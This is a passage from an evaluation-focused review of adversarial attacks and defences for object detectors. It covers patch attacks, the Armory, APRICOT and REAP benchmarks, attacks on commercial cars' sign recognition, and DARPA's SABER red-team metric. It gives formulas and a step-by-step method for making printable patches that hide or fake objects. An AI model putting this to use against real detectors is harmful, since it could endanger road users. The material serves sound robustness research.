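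The attack budget is also hard to standardise. Several attacks have a parameter, $\epsilon$, that is supposed to limit the change to each pixel value. Winter and colleagues found that in one attack $\epsilon$ limits the total change, in another it limits only each step, and in a third a setting of 5 produces changes of 7. In their comparison, the attack with the smallest $L_\infty$ change altered images more visibly than one with a larger change, as measured by LPIPS, which is designed to match human judgement of visual difference.

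### Three ways to make a patch

The Adversarial Patch attack looks for one pattern that works in many situations. The supplement to *AntiStyler* (2026), a paper that proposes a patch defence, gives the original version for classifiers:

$$\hat{P} = \arg\max_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr\left(\hat{y} \mid A(P,x,l,t)\right)\right]$$

Here $A$ applies a transformation $t$, such as rotation or scaling, to the patch $P$ and pastes it onto an image $x$ at location $l$. The label the attacker wants is $\hat{y}$. The attack adjusts the patch to make that label as probable as possible on average over images, locations and transformations. Against a detector, the attacker uses the detector's loss in place of the label's probability.

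Masked PGD applies projected gradient descent to the patch alone:

$$P^{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(P^{k} + \alpha \nabla_{P} L\left(y, h(A(P^{k},x,l,t))\right)\right)$$

The model's output is $h$, and $y$ is the correct answer. Unlike ordinary PGD, the attack only has to keep each pixel between black and full brightness, so the patch can become any picture.

DPatch targets detectors. It maximises the detector's loss on the true labels $y$ and the true boxes $B$ around the objects, averaged over images and random shifts $s$ of the patch:

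$$\hat{P} = \arg\max_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[L\left(A(x,s,P);\, y, B\right)\right]$$

Robust DPatch applies random crops, rotations and brightness changes during optimisation so that the patch still works when the view changes. This is useful for a printed patch, but a digital test on unchanged images does not measure this robustness.

### Compression and patch removal

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Attacks that make small pixel changes often depend on the fine patterns, so compression can destroy those changes. A patch has no limit on contrast and can rely on large shapes and strong colours, most of which survive compression. Winter and colleagues call the effect of JPEG compression on attacks incidental and think compression needs to be combined with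 other defences.

Most defences designed for patches try to find the patch and delete it, a strategy that *DisPatch* (2025) calls "detect and remove". Some find it with a second network trained on examples of patches. Others look for typical features of patches, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or learn what clean images look like and flag whatever doesn't fit. The defence then usually paints the suspicious area black or grey, or fills it with a plausible background. The choice of filling matters little, although the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that black worked better than grey, and that careful restoration helped some defences and harmed others.

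If a patch-removal defence misidentifies a person as a patch and paints over them, it can hide the person from the detector, which is the result an attacker wants.

### Armory's results on overhead images

Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021) tests a detector on 100 satellite photographs from the xView collection. The defence is presumably JPEG compression, Armory's usual baseline for images. Without an attack, the defence lowers mAP from 0.284 to 0.232, a loss of 18%. Under attack, mAP depends on the size of the patch in pixels. The last column is calculated with DARPA's DFOM formula.

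| Attack | Patch size | mAP, no defence | mAP, defended | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 50 × 50 | 0.142 | 0.139 | −0.02 |
| Masked PGD | 75 × 75 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.11 |
| Masked PGD | 100 × 100 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.08 |
| Robust DPatch | 50 × 50 | 0.193 | 0.184 | −0.10 |
| Robust DPatch | 75 × 75 | 0.184 | 0.146 | −0.38 |
| Robust DPatch | 100 × 100 | 0.173 | 0.165 | −0.07 |

The defended detector does worse than the undefended one in four of the six rows. The defence raises mAP by at most 0.023, and lowers it by 0.052 on clean images. Averaging mAP across attacked and clean images is only roughly valid, but on that basis about 70% of images would have to carry a patch before the defence improved overall mAP, even against the attack it handles best.

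A larger patch does not always do more damage. Masked PGD becomes much more effective when the patch grows from 50 to 75 pixels across, but no more effective when it grows to 100. Robust DPatch improves only slightly with four times the area, and is the weaker attack at every size.

The gap between attacks is far wider in Armory's overhead scenario, which uses simulated colour images from above. On the 20 development images, Armory gives these results for the undefended detector:

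| Measure | No attack | Robust DPatch | Adversarial Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Share of objects missed | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Non-existent objects per image | 3.1 | 16.9 | 56.1 |

On the same images, the detector keeps two thirds of its performance under Robust DPatch but 8% under Adversarial Patch. Testing with only Robust DPatch would therefore overstate the detector's robustness. Armory has no result for JPEG compression against Adversarial Patch, for the same software reason as in the street scenario.

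How much can 20 images establish? For a score that counts right and wrong answers, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the true success rate and $n$ the number of images. With $p = 0.6$, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points for 20 images, 10 points for 100 and 1 point for 10,000. mAP is not a simple proportion, and comparisons on the same images are more precise than this, so these margins are only a guide. The difference between 0.43 and 0.05 is large enough to trust, particularly since Adversarial Patch also cut mAP from 0.60 to 0.04 on a separate set of 15 images. Most of the differences that JPEG compression makes on xView are too small to interpret. Armory's tables support the conclusion that compression does not rescue these detectors, but cannot tell a slightly useful defence from a slightly harmful one.

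### A benchmark of eleven patch defences

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, August 2025) reported a much larger test, which compared 11 defences using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. The testers took 1,000 photographs from two public collections and made 94 different patches, which gave 94,000 attacked images. Most of the patches were meant to hide people from the detector. The testers pasted a copy onto every person in a photograph, and the detector was supposed to find the people anyway. Coverage was uneven, because only eight of the attacks ran against all 11 detectors. The other five account for six of the 94 patches.

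The table gives the average precision (AP) for detecting people, as a percentage, of the nine defences that do not rely on a proof. "Worst case" is the lowest score for any combination of attack and detector. Without a defence, average AP was 92.7 on clean images and 30.7 under attack. The DFOM column again comes from DARPA's formula.

| Defence | How it finds a patch | AP under attack | Worst case | AP on clean images | DFOM |
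|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Flags areas unlike the clean images it learned from | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 | 0.74 |
| PAD | Looks for areas that do not belong to their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 | 0.73 |
| NAPGuard | Uses a detector trained to find patches | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 | 0.73 |
| LGS | Looks for abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 | 0.66 |
| Adyolo | Adds "patch" to the classes a detector can report | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 | 0.52 |
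| SAC | Uses a network that outlines patches pixel by pixel | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 | 0.49 |
| Jedi | Looks for areas with unusually high entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 0.45 |
| Zmask | Looks for excessive activity inside the detector | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 | 0.42 |
| DIFFender | Uses an image generator to find and repair patches | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 | 0.41 |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard score almost the same on average. All three would pass DARPA's Phase 2 target of 0.7 for DFOM, but none comes near the final target of 0.95. NutNet has the best worst-case score and is fast, while PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. NAPGuard barely reduces performance on clean images.

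Some failures do not show in the averages. On the YOLOv7 detector, NutNet scored 63.7 under attack, slightly below the detector's 65.1 with no defence. The testers also tried a patch that makes detectors report people who are not there. NutNet and PAD removed all of these false detections, but Adyolo made them more common on five of six detectors. Adyolo is itself a modified people detector, and it mistook the patch for a person.

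### Which metric tracks protection

Zheng and colleagues found it misleading to judge a patch defence, as some developers do, by how accurately it outlines the patch. NAPGuard drew by far the most accurate outlines, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose outlines were only average. Against one attack, NAPGuard's outlines overlapped the true patches by 77% and PAD's by 24%, yet the people detector's average precision was 79 with NAPGuard and 74 with PAD. Covering part of a patch can be enough to stop it working, and a precise outline doesn't help if the defence also covers the person.

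Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend the detector's average precision on the attacked object, because it is highly consistent with defence performance. That consistency is partly true by definition, since they measure defence performance by the same average precision, together with the attack success rate, so the useful part of their finding is the negative result about outlines.

Zheng and colleagues also questioned why natural-looking patches, such as pictures of dogs, are difficult to remove. The usual explanation was that they contain less of the fine detail that makes other patches detectable. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail and concluded that the defences had been trained on too few kinds of patch. Retraining supports this. SAC's AP against a patch style left out of the training data rose from 4 to 71 after it was trained on their more varied collection,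 although Adyolo's rose only from 18 to 22. The natural-looking patches were also weak attacks, leaving AP above 70 even with no defence, so there was less for a defence to recover.

### What an informed attacker changed

In the main comparison, the attacker knew everything about the detector but did not account for the defence. Zheng and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks and concluded that these can "substantially bypass existing defenses". SAC was easy to bypass. LGS failed once the attacker made the patch smooth, because LGS looks for abrupt changes. NutNet had ranked first in the main comparison and DIFFender last, but NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender to the adaptive attacks.

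Zmask and Jedi held up relatively well. They detect properties that a patch seems to need, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. But they ranked seventh and eighth of nine in the ordinary test, so they were not good defences overall.

PAD was hardly affected, but the attack on it may have been too weak. Attackers cannot easily compute gradients through the large image-segmentation model that PAD uses, so the testers attacked it indirectly by making the patch resemble its surroundings. DIFFender's randomness creates a similar difficulty. Researchers have broken many defences that appeared robust only because gradients were hard to obtain, and a better attack might succeed here too. For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, the testers reused the adaptive attacks from the original papers, so each defence faced an attack designed by its own inventors.

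### A different test, a different ranking

*AntiStyler* repeated part of the comparison under other conditions. Its test images contain many kinds of object, with one patch on the object that the detector recognised most confidently. The Adversarial Patch attack cut the mAP of an undefended Faster R-CNN detector from 51.6% to 16.6%. NutNet raised it only to 21.4%, a DFOM of 0.14, and ranked ninth of ten defences. PAD and NAPGuard reached about 27%. The paper's new defence, which it describes as masking pixels with a "random" style, ranked first with 32.5%.

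The developers of a competing defence ran this test. They adjusted their own defence's settings on validation images from the same collection, but used the published code and weights for the other defences. That probably favoured their method, but it is unlikely to explain all of NutNet's fall from first to ninth. A defence tested on pictures of people may not work as well on other objects, so both rankings could be correct for their own scenarios.

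### Attacks that transfer between detectors

Winter and colleagues studied attacks that make small changes across the whole image instead of adding a patch. They computed each attack on one or more detectors and tested it on others. They wanted to know whether attacks computed on convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image, also work on transformers, which compare distant parts of an image directly.

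Their headline finding is that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors, but the results support something narrower. The strongest attack, OSFD, gave these relative losses of mAP when computed on YOLOv3, a convolutional detector:

| Detector attacked | Use of transformers | Loss of mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | None | 91% |
| YOLOX | None | 84% |
| DETR | On top of a convolutional network | 90% |
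| Mask R-CNN (this version) | In the part that extracts image features | 86% |
| DINO | Throughout | 27% |

DETR and Mask R-CNN both use transformers, but their accuracy collapsed under attack, and only DINO resisted. DINO's accuracy loss rose to 40% when the attack was computed on Mask R-CNN, whose feature extractor belongs to the same family as DINO's. The benchmark did not include attacks computed directly on DINO, so its low losses elsewhere may reflect the lack of a suitable substitute model rather than robustness. DINO was also the most accurate detector on clean images, which may have helped.

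Winter and colleagues also tested adversarial training by retraining YOLOv3 on different mixtures of attacked images. The EBAD attack makes a detector mislabel objects, while OSFD disrupts both labels and positions.

| Training images | Clean mAP | mAP under OSFD | mAP under strong EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD only | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| Strong EBAD only | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
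| 75% OSFD, 25% strong EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

The mixture gave nearly the best protection against both attacks and lowered the score on clean images by less than three points. Adding clean images to the training set helped little. A detector trained on a third attack, CAA, scored 53.0 under OSFD when all of its training images were attacked, but 23.0 when only a quarter were.

The row for clean images is an important control because, without it, a reader would credit the whole improvement in mAP to adversarial training. Retraining on clean images alone more than doubled mAP under a weaker version of EBAD, from 22.0 to 48.7, because the detector was originally trained on a different photo collection.

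The attacked test images also seem to have been made for the original detector and not recomputed for each retrained one. The detector trained on OSFD scored slightly higher on some attacked images than on clean ones, which would be strange if those images had been made to fool it. The mixture's success may therefore show that a detector can learn to handle known kinds of disturbance, but its resistance to a new attack remains uncertain.

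### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Image classification has a standard test that detection lacks. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* is a public leaderboard whose organisers wanted to find out which defences work. They count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and consider the answer still unclear.

RobustBench's standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed group of four attacks that need no tuning for each model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these tries several wrong labels in turn. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth queries the model without using gradients, so it can succeed where gradients are misleading. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly after every attack. The main leaderboard uses CIFAR-10 photographs and an $L_\infty$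 budget of 8 steps out of 255.

RobustBench normally excludes models with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation process that runs for every image, because these features can defeat the standard attacks without making a model more robust. Its organisers worry that developers will tailor defences to AutoAttack, so they also welcome adaptive attacks and want the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

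CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists scores of 71.1% and 70.7% for two models from 2023, and 66.1% for one from 2021. It lists only these three models, so the current record on the full leaderboard may well be higher. The model that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 scored 45.8% under twenty-step PGD with the same budget, and AutoAttack would probably have lowered that figure.

Models in the middle of the leaderboard are separated by small differences in robust accuracy. An undated copy of some of its rows in Carlini's *Initial Query* lists the models ranked 30th to 32nd at 59.66%, 59.64% and 59.53%. The test set has 10,000 images, so differences this small could be due to chance. The 31st model was also tested with a budget of about 7.9 instead of 8. Another model has a robust accuracy of 58.63% under AutoAttack and 58.50% when the results of an additional attack are included,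 which suggests that AutoAttack was close to the best known attack for that model but missed a few images.

### One standard test or many scenarios

The best argument for a fixed test is that developers can't choose a weak attack for their own defence. When the organisers of RobustBench reran published defences with AutoAttack, they almost always found lower robustness than the original papers had claimed. A fixed test also makes it practical to use thousands of images and keeps results comparable across years.

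RobustBench's main score covers only small pixel changes, so a CIFAR-10 classifier's high score is no evidence that a street-level detector can withstand a patch attack. The benchmark's normal rules would also exclude DIFFender because it is randomised, but people who use DIFFender still need to know whether it works.

Scenarios test defences in conditions closer to actual use, and NutNet's change of rank shows why they are needed. But every added scenario needs its own images, attacks and computing time, and Armory's overhead tests had only 15 or 20 images. A developer with a dozen scenarios to choose from can also publish only the favourable results.

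It would be reasonable to use the fixed test as an entry requirement and scenarios to decide about a particular system. The scenarios could also use AutoAttack's scoring rule, which takes the lowest score under any attack in the set. Armory reports each attack separately, so its readers can choose between scores of 0.43 and 0.05 for the same overhead detector. Under AutoAttack's rule, the detector would score 0.05, and adding weak attacks could not raise that score.

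## Tests with printed patches, real cameras and real vehicles

Digital tests leave out the printer, the lighting, the camera and the rest of the vehicle's software. Testers can add these in steps, but each step costs more and usually yields fewer measurements.

| Test | What it adds | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Perspective, distance and lighting under the tester's control | Real scenes, real cameras, ink and paper |
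| Patch rendered into a photograph | Real places, objects and light | Printing, and the camera's view of the print |
| Printed patch, photographed | Ink, paper and a real lens | Video, and the rest of the vehicle's software |
| Complete commercial product | The maker's own model and processing | The vehicle's mission, and attacks by other routes |
| Field exercise | A mission, and an attacker who has to gain access | Repeatability, and usually publication |

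### Making a patch that survives a change of view

The usual method for making a printable patch, "expectation over transformation", averages over many random views, as the Adversarial Patch attack does. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, used it against detectors. Each round of the optimisation works like this:

1. Pick a random photograph, and a random position, rotation and size for the patch.
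2. Draw the patch into the photograph and run the detector.
3. Compute the loss for the object that the attacker wants the detector to report, follow the gradient back through the drawing step to the patch's own pixels, and adjust them to lower the loss.

Braunegg and colleagues ran 500 rounds for each patch, with every possible rotation and sizes from 5% to 50% of the image. Changing the size simulates changing the distance. Few other rounds reinforce a detail that helps at only one size or rotation, so the remaining patterns tend to be bold and easy to see.

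The method makes the patch robust only to the changes the attacker simulates. Braunegg and colleagues did not simulate shear, the slant a flat square takes on when seen from the side. As the viewing angle grew, their printed patches became less likely to make the model report the chosen object.

### Simulators and rendered patches

In a simulator, the tester can place the camera and the patch anywhere and repeat a drive exactly. Xu and colleagues used the CARLA simulator for a test in which rendered patches cut a detector's average precision to zero. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues argue that building varied scenes takes a lot of work and that the simulated images are not very realistic. Their benchmark uses real street photographs and simulates only the patch.

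REAP contains 14,651 road signs in 8,433 photographs. For each sign, a program traces the outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it, and picks reference points that show how the sign is tilted. Hingun and colleagues checked all these annotations by eye. The program then draws the patch with the same tilt as the sign.

They match the lighting with a linear formula:

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

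The program sets $\beta$ to the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and $\alpha$ to the difference between the 20th and 80th percentiles. For example, a sign in shade might have values of 0.1 and 0.4 at those percentiles, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, so a black pixel in the patch becomes 0.1 and a white one becomes 0.4. The patch keeps 30% of its contrast, whereas a digitally pasted patch would keep all of it.

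To check the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, and compared the photographs with rendered versions. Using the full perspective instead of simple moving and scaling reduced the error in the position of the patch's corners from 1.72 to 1.13. The comparison shows that the rendered patches look about right, but not that a detector responds to them as it would to printed ones.

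In the main experiment, an attacker with white-box access made one patch for each type of sign, and each patch had to work on signs the attacker had not seen. An attack succeeded if the detector missed a sign or mislabelled it. For comparison, Hingun and colleagues ran the kind of test common in earlier work, which places a clean drawing of a sign on a random background and rotates it slightly. The table gives the attack success rate (%) for three ordinary detectors on the version of REAP that groups signs into 11 shapes and sizes.

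| Patch | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | Drawn signs | 73.1 | 88.6 | 56.9 |
| | REAP | 39.2 | 38.9 | 28.0 |
| 10 × 20 inches | Drawn signs | 88.3 | 91.1 | 72.6 |
| | REAP | 56.1 | 52.8 | 38.4 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Drawn signs | 99.6 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| | REAP | 82.0 | 86.1 | 83.5 |

For the smallest patch, the simpler test overstates the attack by 29 to 50 percentage points. A tester cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the types of sign that were most vulnerable as drawings were not reliably the most vulnerable in photographs. Lighting accounts for much of the gap. When Hingun and colleagues switched off the lighting correction, the attack success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. The choice of perspective method had less effect. Adding random colour changes and noise during optimisation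 barely affected the patches' strength, so attackers could not easily make up the loss.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks on road signs are less effective than people had believed. Their results support this for small patches, but the largest ones still succeeded on more than 80% of signs. Those patches are close in size to the stickers in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, so the new results are compatible with the older, more alarming ones. Hingun and colleagues argue that patches this large would attract attention. They may be right, but Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to pass for graffiti.

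The paper's text also says that the smallest patch increased missed signs by only 8 to 12 percentage points on this version of the benchmark, while the table shows an increase of 23 to 32 points. The text's range is closer to the increase of 11 to 18 points on the main version, which has 100 types of sign. Hingun and colleagues added the main version in a later revision, so some of the text may describe older results.

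Hingun and colleagues also tested adversarial training, with patches in place of small pixel changes. Applying DARPA's DFOM formula to the mAP scores on the main version gives these results:

| Detector | Patch | mAP, no attack or defence | mAP, attack only | mAP, attack and defence | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Smallest | 72.9 | 59.4 | 71.8 | 0.92 |
| Faster R-CNN | Largest | 72.9 | 18.2 | 56.3 | 0.70 |
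| YOLOF | Smallest | 54.8 | 43.5 | 54.7 | 0.99 |
| YOLOF | Largest | 54.8 | 19.4 | 34.1 | 0.42 |
| DINO | Smallest | 68.2 | 60.4 | 80.6 | 2.59 |
| DINO | Largest | 68.2 | 39.5 | 77.8 | 1.33 |

The defence recovers nearly all of the loss from the smallest patch, but much less from the largest patch on two of the three detectors. The scores above 1 for DINO are suspicious, because a defence should not make a detector perform better under attack than it did with no attack. The adversarially trained DINO missed 9.4% of signs with no patch on them and only 1.8% with the smallest patch. It may have learned that patches are usually on signs. Hingun and colleagues suspect overfitting to some of the training patches.

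They then tried a stronger attack, on the 11-class version, that makes a separate patch for each individual sign. Its success rate was 16.0% against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, compared with 5.1% for the shared patches. Against the adversarially trained DINO, its success rate was 2.7%. They found no evidence that the defence was merely hiding its gradients, but they want further research before anyone has full confidence in it.

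### A thousand photographs of printed patches

To build the APRICOT dataset, Braunegg and colleagues at MITRE made 60 patches to trigger false detections of ten kinds of object, such as apples, people and suitcases. Each patch targeted one of three detectors and was about 10 inches across. Twenty volunteers took the printed patches to public places, indoors and outdoors, in the summer of 2019 and photographed them with their phones from various distances and angles, producing 1,011 photographs.

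An attack counts as successful if the detector reports an object at the patch's position with a confidence above 30%. Braunegg and colleagues ignored any detection more than twice the patch's size, because it could be a real object behind the patch, such as a bench. They first pasted the same patches into stored images to get a digital result for comparison. The table shows success rates for all three white-box cases and a selection of the transfer attacks, which Braunegg and colleagues call black-box.

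| Patch made for | Detector tested | Chosen object: pasted | Chosen object: printed | Any object: pasted | Any object: printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |
| Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | 37% | 5% | 84% | 34% |
| SSD | Faster R-CNN | 8% | 14% | 71% | 39% |
| RetinaNet | SSD | 1% | 0% | 62% | 15% |

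Printed patches rarely made a detector report the object the attacker chose, but often made it report a different one. Detectors tended to label round patches as kites, umbrellas or frisbees, and square ones as televisions or books. White-box access helped less than one might expect. Patches made for SSD worked better on Faster R-CNN than on SSD itself, so in that case the detector's weaknesses mattered more than the attacker's knowledge.

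Distance explains part of the difference between pasted and printed patches. The pasted patches filled between 5% and 25% of the image, but the printed ones, when photographed, typically filled about 2%. Among Faster R-CNN patches that covered less than 10% of the image, the white-box success rate for the chosen object was 7% when pasted and 15% when printed, but the rate for any object still fell from 80% to 41%. The data cannot cleanly separate the effect of distance from those of ink, light and lens, because even within this group the printed patches were probably smaller. The effect of distance also matters for a car, since a roadside sign stays small in the picture for most of the approach.

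Some of APRICOT's more detailed results depend on very few photographs. Braunegg and colleagues report that patches seen from a severe angle were the most likely to produce false detections of any kind, but only 15 photographs show patches from such an angle. Only 11 of the 344 photographs of Faster R-CNN patches show the patch filling at least 10% of the image.

Braunegg and colleagues also trained a detector to find the patches, using ordinary images with patches pasted in. It found the printed patches with an average precision of 0.94, even though they were made for other models. A detector trained on patches of random noise also scored 0.94. Both had probably learned to look for a bright, busy square or circle, so an attacker could evade them by giving the patch duller colours.

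This weakness affects any defence tested on APRICOT. The patches were printed before the defence existed, so a good score shows only that the defence copes with attackers who know nothing about it. Printing new patches for every defence and sending volunteers out again would be slow and expensive.

### A green screen in place of the patch

DAPRICOT, Armory's green-screen scenario, solves this problem without printed patches. Software replaces the green area in each photograph with whatever pattern the attacker has computed. The place, the camera and the position of the board are still real. Testers don't have to return to the site, so they can tailor a new patch to each defence and still compare all the defences on the same photographs.

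Masked PGD succeeded 99% of the time in Armory's DAPRICOT results, while the printed patches in APRICOT succeeded at most 17% of the time. The two tests use different photographs and possibly different detectors, so the gap is only suggestive, but an attacker who can optimise against the stored photograph has a large advantage over one who must prepare for every possible view.

Robust DPatch was weaker, and JPEG compression did not help against it:

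| Patch size | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 51% | 60% |
| Medium | 61% | 65% |
| Large | 55% | 63% |

The attack succeeded more often with compression than without it at every patch size. With a test size of 100, each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points, so this is weak evidence that compression helps the attacker, but stronger evidence that it does not protect the detector. Unlike in APRICOT and REAP, larger patches were not clearly more effective.

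### Tests on commercial cars

Academic tests usually attack a detector that anyone can download. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* instead tested four unnamed car models from the best-selling brands in the United States. It estimates that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023. The testers used three published attacks to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars. Because car makers keep their detectors secret, these were transfer attacks, computed on publicly available detectors.

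The attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. Poor reproduction of the attacks is unlikely to explain the difference, because on the original academic detectors the reproduced attacks succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, close to or above the 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% reported in the original papers.

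The other two combinations must have worked every time to produce that overall rate. For one such case, the original paper had reported a transfer success rate below 20%. Academic results therefore overstated the threat to most of the cars but understated it for at least one function of a car on sale.

The testers think the cars' memory for signs is part of the explanation. The cars seem to keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, however long that takes, whereas ordinary tracking software keeps a detection for a few seconds at most. The testers inferred this from the cars' behaviour because the software is secret.

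A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a car has $n$ opportunities to detect a sign, and that the attack succeeds at each one with probability $q$, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to succeed only once:

$$\Pr(\text{hide}) = q^n, \qquad \Pr(\text{appear}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

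With $q = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, the chance of hiding the sign is 3%, and the chance of creating a false one is 97%. An attack that works 90% of the time would hide a sign through all ten opportunities in 35% of attempts. Successive video frames look alike, so real successes are not independent, and hiding a sign is probably easier than this formula implies. Still, the testers found that the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% under the older measures to 6.6% or less once the testers accounted for memory, even with white-box access.

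The average over single frames that most component tests report is therefore a poor guide to an attack's effect on a car. It overstates the danger of hiding attacks and can understate the danger of false signs. The commercial tests covered only hiding attacks, so they provide little evidence of how often these cars would accept a false sign.

The tests also stopped at the point where the car shows the driver which sign it has recognised. Whether a car then brakes or speeds depends on its other software and on the driver. The tests left out SysAdv, a hiding attack from 2023, because nobody had shown that it transfers between models. A new attack designed around the cars' memory might do better than the three tested.

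### SABER's field exercises

DARPA's SABER programme goes further by measuring how an attack affects a mission. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, criticised earlier work as "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data used for retraining or the links between components.

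According to DARPA's announcement of March 2025, the 24-month programme consists of four months of preparation, two nine-month exercises and two months for writing up. In one exercise, an autonomous ground vehicle drives to a goal while attackers try to reduce its average speed. In the other, drones with rotors fly reconnaissance or strike missions, and attackers try to lower the share that succeed. The owners of the vehicles and drones supply them, and a separate government team carries out the attacks.

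Each exercise has week-long experiments in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In month 1 the attackers use only existing tools, which sets a baseline. Contractors improve the tools between experiments. The attackers may print patches, break into computers or interfere with sensors by radio, as long as the attack works by affecting the system's AI. For example, they may hack into a vehicle to change its model's parameters, but not to take over its steering directly.

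The announcement does not promise the attackers passwords, preinstalled backdoors or model parameters in advance. However, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the experiments will compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. DARPA does not define "hidden-box", which presumably means no access to the model at all. Comparing these levels on one vehicle would show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge, which the commercial tests could not measure.

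The programme's score is the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric:

$$\mathrm{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. (In DARPA's earlier GARD scores, $P$ was performance under attack alone.) $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, both scaled between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta$ reflect the importance of each quantity and, according to DARPA's slides for bidders, sum to one. A better attack makes the denominator smaller and the score higher. The targets are increases of 10% over the baseline by month 3, 20% by month 6 and 40% by month 9.

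For example, suppose that the three weights are equal and an attack slows a vehicle from 10 to 6 km/h, so that $P = 0.6$. With $T = 0.5$ and $C = 0.4$, the average of the three is 0.5 and ARTE is 2.0. The month 9 target would be 2.8. The attackers could reach it without slowing the vehicle more, by cutting $T$ to 0.25 and $C$ to 0.22. That might be progress, since a cheap and fast attack is a greater threat. But a higher ARTE does not by itself mean more damage to the mission.

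The formula can give a failed attack a better score than a successful one. An attack that has no effect and takes almost no time or money has $P = 1$, with $T$ and $C$ close to zero. With equal weights, its ARTE is about 3, which is better than the score of the attack that slowed the vehicle by 40%. DARPA could prevent this by giving performance a very large weight or by requiring a minimum effect. The slides sketch a "feasibility boundary" that might serve this purpose, but do not define it.

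For the drones, the slides define $P$ as the mission failure rate divided by the mission success rate, so a more damaging attack would raise $P$ and wrongly lower the score. The announcement's definition avoids this problem. The slides also call $1/\mathrm{ARTE}$ a stand-in for security risk, but it falls as attacks improve, when the risk should rise.

SABER measures the effects of attacks, and DARPA told bidders that it was "not interested in defense" and that making the tested systems more robust was out of scope. The attackers will, however, share what they learn with the systems' owners. In GARD's terms, SABER compares a system's performance with and without an attack but does not compare defended and undefended systems, so it could show that a vehicle is vulnerable without showing which defence would help.

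*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) describes a $3.9 million contract for attack techniques and vulnerability assessments, although its headline refers to defence. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests.

DARPA had planned to begin in November 2025, but HigherGov (2026), which collects data on government contracts, gives 1 February 2026 as the start of BAE's contract. If the programme's schedule runs from that date, the first experiment with the ground vehicle was due in June 2026, the month 9 experiment is due in February 2027, and the drone exercise will last until November 2027. DARPA appears to have published no results by early October 2026. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and DARPA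 must approve any publication, so outsiders may never see detailed figures.

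## Poisoning tests that retrain the model

A tester can measure an inference-time attack by training one model and attacking it thousands of times. Poisoning changes the training data, so the tester has to train a new model for every new amount of poison and every new defence. The amount of training required has kept many published tests small.

### One test, many training runs

A single run of a poisoning test goes as follows.

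1. Choose the source class, whose images the attacker wants the model to mislabel, and the target class, which is the wrong label the attacker wants.
2. Poison some of the training examples. For some attacks, the attacker first trains a separate model on which to compute the changes.
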